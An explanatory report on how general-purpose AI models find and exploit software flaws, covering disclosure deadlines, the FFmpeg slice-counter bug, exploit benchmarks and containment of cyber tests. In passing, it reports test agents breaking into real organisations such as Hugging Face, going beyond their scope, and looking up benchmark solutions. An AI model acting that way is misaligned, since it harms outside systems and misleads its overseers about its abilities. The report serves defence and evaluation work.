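# AI models that find software vulnerabilities during testing, and whether AI developers should use them for defence

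## What is a software vulnerability, and how is an AI model tested for finding one?

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, can now read a program's code, find security flaws in it and write attacks that use them. AI developers and outside bodies, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), test new models for this ability before release. In 2026, several models attacked real organisations' systems during these tests. Both companies have also used their models for defence, and Anthropic has had Claude search hundreds of open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and reuse) for flaws that their owners could then repair. Whether AI developers should do this defensive work depends partly on how flaws are found and repaired, a process that until recently was slow and done mostly by people.

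A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do something the software should not allow. Most programming mistakes are not vulnerabilities. A misplaced button, for example, annoys people but doesn't let anyone do anything they shouldn't be able to do. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. A flaw can exist in a program for years before anyone writes an exploit for it.

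### Memory errors and logic errors

A hypothetical photo viewer sets aside space in memory for a 100-character caption. Each photo file records the length of its caption, and the viewer copies that many characters into memory without checking that they fit. A 5,000-character caption will overwrite whatever the computer had stored next to that space. The viewer usually then crashes, but an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may be able to take control of the viewer on the computer of anyone who opens the photo.

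A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes a part of memory that it should leave alone. In one common form, called use-after-free, a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up for other purposes. Memory errors usually make a program crash before long. Security researchers have relied on this for decades, using tools called fuzzers that feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes.

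Suppose a clinic's website lets patients log in to read their test results. The site checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the results on the page belong to that visitor, so any patient can read any other patient's results. This is a logic error, where a program runs normally but permits what its rules forbid. A tool that only looks for crashes will miss this error, which causes no crash and can be found only by knowing the intended rule.

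Both kinds appear in Anthropic's public list of flaws that its models have found in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). As of 2 November, most of the entries with a standard catalogue number were memory errors, but the list also includes login bypasses and permissions that the software failed to enforce.

### From discovery to an installed patch

Suppose a researcher or an AI model finds the caption flaw in the photo viewer. The flaw is then a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. The finder may have only a crash to go on. In triage, someone checks whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and whether it is already known. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), when one of Claude's findings is triaged, a person at Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report.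 By Anthropic's own count, 3,225 of the 5,087 findings it had reported by 2 November 2026 went straight to maintainers without the same independent check.

The report goes privately to the maintainer, the person (often a volunteer) who looks after the software and decides which changes go in. For commercial software, it goes to the company, or vendor. Reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after an agreed time is called coordinated disclosure. The maintainer confirms the problem and writes a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability. For the photo viewer, one extra check on the caption's length would be enough.

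Public notice of a vulnerability usually comes with a number, such as CVE-2026-29198, from a worldwide catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). According to MITRE, the American non-profit organisation behind the catalogue, an authorised numbering body assigns the number after someone reports a flaw, and the flaw then goes on the public list. Each number refers to one specific vulnerability, so that different parties can discuss it "knowing they are referring to the same thing", as the CVE Program puts it. The code-hosting site GitHub issues its own advisories with separate numbers, so a flaw may have two. Some flaws have no number at all because maintainers release a fix without announcing it. The number of CVEs is therefore a poor measure of how many flaws have been found or fixed.

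Assessors also rate each flaw as low, medium, high or critical, according to the damage an attacker could do with it. Many add a score out of ten from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale on which 9 and above is critical. CVE-2026-29198, a flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let an outsider skip the login and act as an administrator, scored 9.8. A flaw in the publishing platform Ghost that let anyone read its database without logging in scored 9.1. These ratings are judgements, and assessors disagree. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) separately lists up to three ratings for a single finding, from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer.

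A patch protects users only once they install it. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, uses the term "patch gap" for the time between a fix's release and its installation. During that time the caption flaw is an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability that many systems have not yet patched. The patch helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. AI models are good at turning a patch into an exploit, according to Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, suggests assuming that attackers need no time to do this. Silvanovich offers this as a reasonable but imperfect assumption, not a measurement.

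### How long a flaw stays secret

Publishing a flaw immediately tells attackers about it before the vendor can fix it, but the vendor has little reason to hurry if the finder promises never to publish. The usual compromise, which Anthropic calls the industry's long-standing convention, is to publish 90 days after the report, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. The wait after a patch varies. Project Zero allowed 30 days from 2021, and the security firm Trail of Bits adopted the same rule in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

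In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old deadlines were based on two assumptions, that people write fixes at human speed and that rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw, is unlikely. AI has weakened both assumptions, because a model can help write the fix and another model could find the same flaw. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure.

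| Policy | Deadline after the report | If a patch comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Usual convention | 90 days | About 45 days after the patch |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | No effect on the date |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | Full technical details 30 days after the patch |

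For now, Project Zero's fixed date keeps a flaw private until day 90 even if the vendor patches it within a week. Under the old rule, that flaw became public after about five weeks. A vendor that patches on day 89 loses the month it used to have for getting the patch to users.

The two organisations disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it should not, because severity doesn't affect whether attackers will find the flaw. Anthropic gives maintainers longer to fix less severe flaws, which makes sense if maintainers' time is the main constraint. The difference is smaller in practice because Project Zero only reports flaws of substantial severity. Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately could backfire, because a company that saw no hope of meeting it might stop trying. This is one reason for the gradual schedule.

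Deadlines can also vary under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A maintainer who is making progress may get 14 more days, and the target for a flaw that attackers are already using is seven days. The policy's new timetable does not cover findings that no person has reviewed.

### Three kinds of test

Testers usually examine a model as an agent, which works through many steps on its own using tools such as a command line. Each attempt at a task is called a run. The same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so testers repeat tasks.

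The results that are easiest to compare come from benchmarks built on known flaws. Every model faces the same problems, and testers know in advance that each problem contains a flaw. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the ExploitGym benchmark has 898 problems drawn from real software, including the core of the Linux operating system and the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. However, a model may have seen a published flaw in its training data, or may look for the solutions, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A score on old flaws also can't show whether a model would find one that nobody has noticed.

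In a capture-the-flag exercise, the solver must break into a target to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Human hackers have long trained this way. Scoring an AI agent is simple because it either has the flag at the end or does not. Anthropic began its cyber testing in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges. Irregular, a company that builds and runs tests for AI developers, recommends the format for narrow skills in *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*. Examples include finding a flaw or developing an exploit against a particular server, and real break-ins usually take more than one such skill.

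A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. An agent may have to get into one machine, find a password there and use it to reach the next. Ranges can overlap with capture-the-flag tests. In a test that AISI ran in July 2026, for example, agents had to get through three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. A range can show whether a model can sustain a long operation, but how well the result applies to a real company depends on how closely the range resembles that company's network.

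All these tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. A success proves that the model has the ability, so it sets a lower bound on the model's abilities, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) puts it. A failure may only mean that the testers gave the agent too little time or the wrong tools.

### Why testers remove safeguards and sometimes allow internet access

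Developers add cyber safeguards to their released models, which are filters and monitors that block misuse for hacking. Testers often switch these off because they otherwise couldn't tell whether a model failed for lack of skill or because a filter stopped it. A filter that works today also may not stop a determined attacker next month. OpenAI (2026) says in its account of the Hugging Face break-in that it ran the test without safeguards to estimate the models' maximum ability.

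Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a separate layer of protection, and some tests weaken it too. OpenAI's models in the July test were less likely to refuse. The Claude models in the incidents Anthropic disclosed the same month ran without their filters but kept their safety training, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

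Internet access is more contentious. Human attackers use the internet to look things up and download tools, so a model tested offline may perform worse than it would in an attacker's hands. AISI gave this reason for allowing access in its July test. In Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, similarly argues that testers need to get as close as possible to the real threat. The same article points out that technology firms have kept their test environments offline for a generation to prevent dangerous software from hurting anyone outside. Most of Anthropic's cyber tests run offline. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, after its agents used it to target real people.

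The safety of these tests depends heavily on the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. Testers have taken a capable model, removed some of its protections and instructed it to break into computer systems. Anthropic writes that such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Containment can be partial. AISI's sandbox separated the agents from the institute's own systems but deliberately allowed internet access. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox.

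Testers also set a scope, the set of systems and actions that the test permits. They can write it into the agent's instructions or enforce it with technical barriers. The instructions in AISI's test named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify how the agents could use the internet (OpenAI, 2026). *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, warns against relying on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards alone. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) likewise concludes that containment should hold even when a model tests its limits.

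### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

An attacker and a defender looking at the photo viewer do the same work until the last step. Both read the code, notice the missing check and build a file that triggers the crash. A defender may also write a full exploit, because proof that the flaw is dangerous is the fastest way to persuade a busy maintainer. The two differ in whether they had permission to look and what they do with the result, and neither difference is visible in the code they ask a model to write.

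Safeguards based on a request's content therefore also hinder defenders. Hugging Face had this problem while investigating the July break-in. Notes by Lex (2026), a personal blog, relays the company's complaint that the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish an "incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face staff instead used GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. OpenAI has since accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives vetted defenders wider use of its models, and Anthropic lifts some safeguards for security professionals whose work it has verified.

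## How does a general-purpose model find flaws that people and older tools missed?

An AI model can read a program's code, guess where one of the programmer's assumptions might fail, and run the program to test the guess. Human researchers do the same, but they have time for only a small part of the world's software. Fuzzers, which are automated testing tools, can try millions of inputs, but they generate them without regard to what the code is for. Many of the flaws models have found were too unusual for a fuzzer to hit by chance, and were in code that people assumed someone else had checked.

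### The search procedure

The most detailed public description is *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic's own researchers explain how they used the model to search open-source projects for flaws. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations.

The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection, and ask an agent to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code and guesses what could go wrong. It then runs the program to test the guess, sometimes with a debugger (a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its memory), and repeats this as needed. At the end, it either reports that it found nothing or describes a flaw, with an input that triggers it and steps for reproducing it.

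The researchers run many agents in parallel and tell each one to concentrate on a different file, because otherwise the agents could find the same flaw hundreds of times. The model first scores every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw, and the researchers start with the highest-scoring files. A file that only defines constants scores 1, while one that handles logins or raw data from the internet may score 5. Finally, another agent reads each report to filter out false reports and flaws that are real but would affect almost nobody.

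The researchers build very little security expertise into this procedure. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions for using them. The model found flaws by two methods that human flaw-hunters also use. In Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, it found nothing by fuzzing or reading the code, so it went through the record of past changes. There it found a security fix, and then another place in the code that needed the same fix but had never received it. In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, it searched for functions that programmers often misuse and found a place where the code joined several pieces of text without checking that the result would fit.

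Part of the models' advantage is that they can search more widely than people do. Carlini and colleagues write that the models can search essentially every important file, including those a person would skip on the assumption that "someone would have checked that before". Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw of this kind in the operating system FreeBSD. The flaw let an outsider take complete control of a server that shared files over a network.

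The FreeBSD mistake was a plain one. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes a test by AISLE, a security firm with its own AI system for finding flaws. Fort gave the faulty function to eight smaller and cheaper models, and all eight spotted the problem. Fort concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model. This task was much easier than Anthropic's, because Fort had already picked out the right function and explained what it did. However, AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that small models also detected the flaw when they worked inside a simple tool for scanning whole codebases. AISLE has a commercial interest in Fort's conclusion, but the evidence supports it for plain mistakes like this one.

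### What fuzzers do well and what they miss

A fuzzer usually starts with examples of valid input and changes them at random. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches, and when an input reaches a new part, they keep it and change it further. A fuzzer doesn't need any knowledge of the program's purpose, and it can run day and night. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, provides fuzzing for important open-source software, and Claude found flaws in some projects that had been fuzzed for millions of hours.

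Random changes to a program's input work badly when a flaw needs several unlikely conditions at once. Suppose a program only reaches the faulty code if it receives a valid spreadsheet, correctly compressed, with a particular value in one cell. Almost every random change will damage the file, and the program will reject it long before reaching that code. Existing fuzzers rarely reached the faulty line in OpenSC because many other conditions had to hold first.

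Tests can miss a flaw even when they run the faulty code. CGIF, a library for GIF images, relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. It nearly always is, but GIF compression builds a table of repeated patterns and adds an extra marker to the output when the table is full. Opus 4.6 found that the compressed data could then be larger than the original and overflow the space set aside for it. Carlini and colleagues point out that tests could have run every line and every branch of CGIF without exposing this flaw, because it depends on a very specific sequence of operations.

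### A worked example: the FFmpeg flaw

FFmpeg is a library for reading and writing video, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. It is also one of the most thoroughly tested software projects. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format.

H.264 divides each frame of a video into one or more slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When FFmpeg decodes a block, it sometimes uses pixels from the block next to it, but only if both belong to the same slice. It checks this using a table that records the slice number for every position in the frame.

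Each table entry is a 16-bit number, so it can hold any value from 0 to 65,535. The counter that numbers the slices is a 32-bit number, which can go into the billions. FFmpeg first fills the whole table with 65,535, a value reserved for positions that don't yet belong to any slice.

Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so the counter never gets near the reserved value. But a specially made frame could have 65,536 slices, numbered from 0 to 65,535. If a block in the last slice is at the left edge of the picture, there is no block to its left, so the table still holds the reserved value for that position. When FFmpeg decodes the block, it compares that value with the slice number and finds that they match.

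| Slice that FFmpeg is decoding | Table value for the empty position | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65,535 | Different slice (correct) |
| 65,534 | 65,535 | Different slice (correct) |
| 65,535 | 65,535 | Same slice (wrong) |

FFmpeg then treats a block that does not exist as a real neighbour, writes outside the memory it should be using, and crashes.

The reserved value dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned the mistake into a vulnerability. According to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. A likely reason is that the line runs the same way for slice 3 as for slice 3,000. A fuzzer that looks for new parts of the program therefore gets no signal to add more slices. Someone reading the code can instead ask what happens if the counter reaches the reserved value.

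FFmpeg's maintainers have since patched the flaw. Carlini and colleagues did not rate it critical and thought an attacker would struggle to turn it into a working exploit, so the discovery is better evidence of the model's ability to read code than of danger to users. Mythos Preview did not find every flaw in FFmpeg. AISLE later reported six high- and critical-severity flaws there, including one from 2007.

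The oldest flaw that Anthropic described in April was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for security and runs many firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The maintainers have patched this flaw too.

### Why a crash is good evidence

Language models sometimes report flaws that don't exist, and maintainers then waste time looking for them. False reports are easier to prevent with memory errors because the agent supplies an input along with its report. Anyone can check the report by running the program on that input, instead of relying on the model's explanation. Researchers also use a tool called an address sanitizer, which detects memory errors even when they wouldn't otherwise stop the program. Anthropic's researchers reported 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser, and all of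 them were real.

A crash doesn't show how serious an error is, so triage is still necessary.

Fort's experiments show why it is risky to rely on a model's reading of the code alone. Fort gave six models the FreeBSD function before and after the patch, three times each. All six reported the flaw in the original every time, but only one consistently recognised that the patched version was safe. Three called the patched version vulnerable every time, so their answers would not help a maintainer tell flawed code from safe code. Fort suspects that the prompt encouraged the models to look for flaws.

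Logic errors are harder to confirm, because the program runs normally. An agent could still test the clinic's website by logging in as one patient and requesting another's results. But receiving them proves there is a flaw only if the model is right about the rule the site was supposed to enforce, because some websites publish certain records on purpose.

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. They say it found ways to log in without a password and to become an administrator without permission. They acknowledge that their near-perfect check does not work for logic errors like these. They gave no details of the web application logic errors they had reported, because none had a patch yet. Most of the examples they described were memory errors, which they chose partly because these are easy to verify. Their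 post is therefore much stronger evidence of skill with memory errors than with logic errors.

### What a search costs

The researchers ran their agent about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total, and found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems, many of them less serious. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but that understates the cost of finding it, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means about 40, the average cost was up to $500 per finding. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. These figures cover only the runs, not triage by people.

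A model finds flaws in many more projects when it makes repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, looked for new flaws in open-source projects. It found them in 5% of the projects with one attempt per project, and in more than 33% with 30 attempts.

It is hard to tell whether a rise in discoveries comes from better models or from more spending. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted high and critical flaws from 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in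 free use of Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview found just one low-severity flaw in curl, a data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already checked its code with several AI tools. This suggests that some of the model's success elsewhere came from searching code that nobody had yet searched with a good model.

### From fuzzers to DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Automatic flaw-finding is older than language models. From 2014 to 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which fully automatic systems attacked and defended programs the organisers had written for the contest. Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google, had found a flaw in the widely used database SQLite. SecurityWeek reported that 150 hours of processor time spent on fuzzing afterwards failed to find the same flaw.

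In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems to find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws themselves, so that they could not be in any model's training data. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. Some news reports give lower figures for the final, 77% and 61%, because DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. A later study by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, puts this number at 25, of which the teams patched 12.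 Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize.

Many of the planted flaws could be found without a language model. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also work at Georgia Tech, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software after the competition. They gave it up to six hours per target and three tries, under easier conditions than the teams had faced. The last column below gives the number of flaws that neither the fuzzer nor the teams found.

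| Programming language | Planted flaws | The fuzzer found | Only the teams found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Zhang and colleagues give language models most of the credit for the 22 flaws that only the teams found. Nearly all the teams used ordinary fuzzing, and one team that added only language models to it found several flaws that the fuzzer had missed. The models could work out a complicated file format from the code and write a valid file. They could also deal with conditions that random changes almost never satisfy, such as a requirement that text match a particular pattern.

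For 15 of the 22 flaws, however, the teams' systems were examining a recent change to the code, so they already knew roughly where to look. The competition's design also partly explains the difference between C and Java. The organisers made many of the C flaws easy to find to test how well the systems could patch them. The fuzzer also had worse starting examples for Java. The two C flaws that nobody found involved encryption or similar calculations, which the language models kept getting wrong.

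The seven teams spent $359,000 in the final, including $82,000 on language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA also gives an average cost of $152 per successful task, but a task could be a patch or the assessment of a bug report, so this is not the cost of finding a flaw. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 each, which overstates what one efficient system would need to spend, because the teams often found the same flaws and the total also covered patches.

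Reliability mattered as much as clever methods. Team Atlanta built much of its lead after its closest rivals' systems stopped working. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a system using basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. After the final, DARPA offered another $1.4 million in prizes for work on important real-world software, and the teams had found 83 flaws by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

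One finalist's system had 53 separate components. Anthropic's 2026 procedure needs little more than a container, a short instruction and many copies of one model. This difference suggests that the models can now do much of the work for which engineers previously had to build other components.

### Where the skill came from

Anthropic's researchers say that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and that these abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If this is right, a developer that makes a model better at programming will also make it better at finding and exploiting flaws, whether or not the developer intends to.

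This explanation fits how Mythos Preview works. To find the FFmpeg flaw, the model had to follow a number through the code and notice that two parts of the program used different sizes for it. Programmers do this when they fix ordinary bugs. Mythos Preview also outscored every other model at the time on a range of coding tests. In 2025, Anthropic similarly described Claude's earlier success in capture-the-flag exercises as a by-product of building generally useful assistants.

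But the best evidence that this skill did not arise purely by accident comes from the same 2025 post. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had a small team work specifically on Claude's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Claude Opus 4.1, a more expensive model only two months older, at finding flaws in code. If any of that work carried over into later models such as Mythos Preview, general progress is only part of the explanation.

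The two accounts could both be true. Anthropic may have trained its models to find flaws, and the ability to exploit them may then have emerged without specific training. The 2025 team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation, and the 2026 statement immediately follows a discussion of how much better Mythos Preview had become at writing exploits.

Fort's experiments also cast some doubt on the idea that security skill simply follows from general ability. Fort showed more than 25 models a short piece of Java code that looked vulnerable but was safe. Several small, cheap models correctly judged it safe, while many larger and more expensive ones did not. This is weak evidence because the test used one snippet rather than a search lasting hours.

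A better test would compare two models whose training differed only in the security work. Without that comparison, Anthropic's explanation remains only plausible. It comes from the company that trained the model, and outsiders can do little to check it.

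## How well can current models find and exploit flaws?

AI models could already find many flaws by early 2026. Since then, they have improved more at exploiting flaws, which means turning them into working attacks. In February, the best public models almost never managed this by themselves. By December, two OpenAI models could take over a well-defended simulated company network without human help.

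### Why exploiting a flaw is harder than finding it

A 5,000-character caption that crashes the photo viewer is enough to show that the flaw exists. Taking control of the computer requires much more work, because the attacker must find out what lies next to the caption in memory and then choose characters that replace it with something useful.

Modern systems include defences that make flaws harder to exploit. Many load programs at random positions in memory, so an attacker doesn't know what they are overwriting. Browsers also isolate the code that web pages run, so taking over one part of the browser doesn't give access to the rest. An attacker may need one flaw to learn where things are in memory, another to change them and a third to get past the isolation.

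In Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that the model found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. But when Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

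Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which wrote a working exploit in 181 attempts and got partway in 29 more. Because these figures count attempts, the model may have exploited fewer than 181 different flaws. The exploits worked against the JavaScript engine running by itself, without the defences that protect the rest of the browser.

Anthropic saw the same pattern in a test on about a thousand open-source projects. The model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into the software, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it can cause on a five-level severity scale, from level 1, a basic crash, to level 5, where the attacker has complete control over what the program does next.

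Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases and level 2 about 100 times, but level 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 minor crashes (levels 1 and 2), at least twice as many as either earlier model, and a handful at levels 3 and 4. It also took control of ten fully patched programs (level 5), which neither earlier model did.

### What Mythos Preview could exploit in April 2026

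Carlini and colleagues also had Mythos Preview attack real software with all its standard defences on.

| Target | Consequence | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD file server, from the internet | Complete control of the server | None after the first instruction |
| Linux, from an ordinary user's account | Complete control of the machine | None after the first instruction |
| Web browsers, through a malicious page | In one case, reading data from another website; in another, changing the core of the operating system | The model built the first stage alone, and researchers worked with it to extend the attack |
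| Software that runs virtual machines, from inside one of them | Possible crash of the host machine, but no working exploit | Not applicable |
| Linux, over the network | No working exploit | Not applicable |

Opus 4.6 could exploit the same FreeBSD flaw, but only with a person guiding it. The researchers also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote a working exploit for more than half of them. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four previously unknown flaws into a single attack on Linux.

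The model reduces the expertise an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight, and had a complete exploit the next morning. Professional testers said some of the exploits it wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

Outsiders could not check most of these results in April because the flaws had no patches yet. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of many of the unpublished reports and exploits so that it can later prove it had them at the time, but the fingerprints cannot show that an exploit works.

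Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. This is the clearest limit that Anthropic reported, and it is unclear whether a later model has overcome it. The nearest result is from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control, according to SecurityWeek. That doesn't settle the question, because an attack is easier from an existing account on the machine than from a network connection alone.

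### Scores on exploit benchmarks

CyberGym tests a step between finding a flaw and exploiting it. The model receives a description of one of 1,507 old flaws and must write an input that triggers it. An attempt counts only if the input crashes the flawed version of the program but not the patched one. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, gives scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI uses an updated score of 74% for Opus 4.6.

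Epoch AI considers the CyberGym benchmark nearly saturated. The best models can cause some kind of crash in more than 95% of its tasks, and about 5% of the task descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. The benchmark is therefore no longer much use for comparing the best models.

ExploitBench is a harder test, which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built from 41 patched flaws in V8, the component of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that the model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it. Software then checks which of 16 abilities the model has gained, up to running arbitrary code. Chrome's protection for isolating JavaScript's memory stays switched on during the test.

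Mythos Preview reached the top level for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it with the same tools, although one did so for two flaws with its own specialised tools. *ExploitBench* (2026) concluded that publicly available models could not yet reliably get past the wall, but would probably learn to. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of software. Of its 898 flaws, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from Linux. The model is given an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an attack that retrieves a hidden flag. Another AI model then checks whether the attack used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues first ran the test with standard defences off, then turned them on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved.

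| Model | Exploited the intended flaw | Captured the flag by any route | Exploited the intended flaw with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Standard defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. These defences are still worth having, but defenders can no longer assume they will make a flaw harmless.

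The second column of results is also evidence about finding flaws. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags, and Mythos Preview 69, through flaws that the task had not pointed out. Usually the model found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Sometimes it concluded that the intended flaw would not work and searched the program for another.

Some of these scores understate the models' skill. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved fewer tasks, because it often decided early on that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. The time limit also lowered the score of the strongest model, Mythos Preview, which was still solving new tasks well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

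A perfect score is probably impossible. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the required attack, so some tasks can't be solved without cheating, which may have caused the misconduct in July. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 42.4%, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's results. If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, the model solved about 380, or roughly two-thirds of those that are probably solvable. The two scores are only roughly comparable unless both models were tested with the same time limit and settings.

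GPT-6 Astra also outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a test that Irregular, an outside testing company, ran with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that use real systems, while Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

### Could the models be remembering known flaws?

All three benchmarks use published flaws, which models may have memorised during training. OpenAI's own results suggest that this could be a serious problem. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

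Memory may explain some of that difference, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. Lee and Brumley chose flaws that people already knew, or strongly suspected, an attacker could use to take control. People have had less time to find out whether an attacker could do the same with a flaw that is only weeks old.

Models don't succeed only by remembering published flaws. Mythos Preview exploited the FreeBSD flaw before anyone had published it, and GPT-6 Astra found two new flaws by itself while OpenAI was testing it on recent ones. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Attackers had stolen from all 12, only after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit every contract within eight tries, taking a simulated $35 million.

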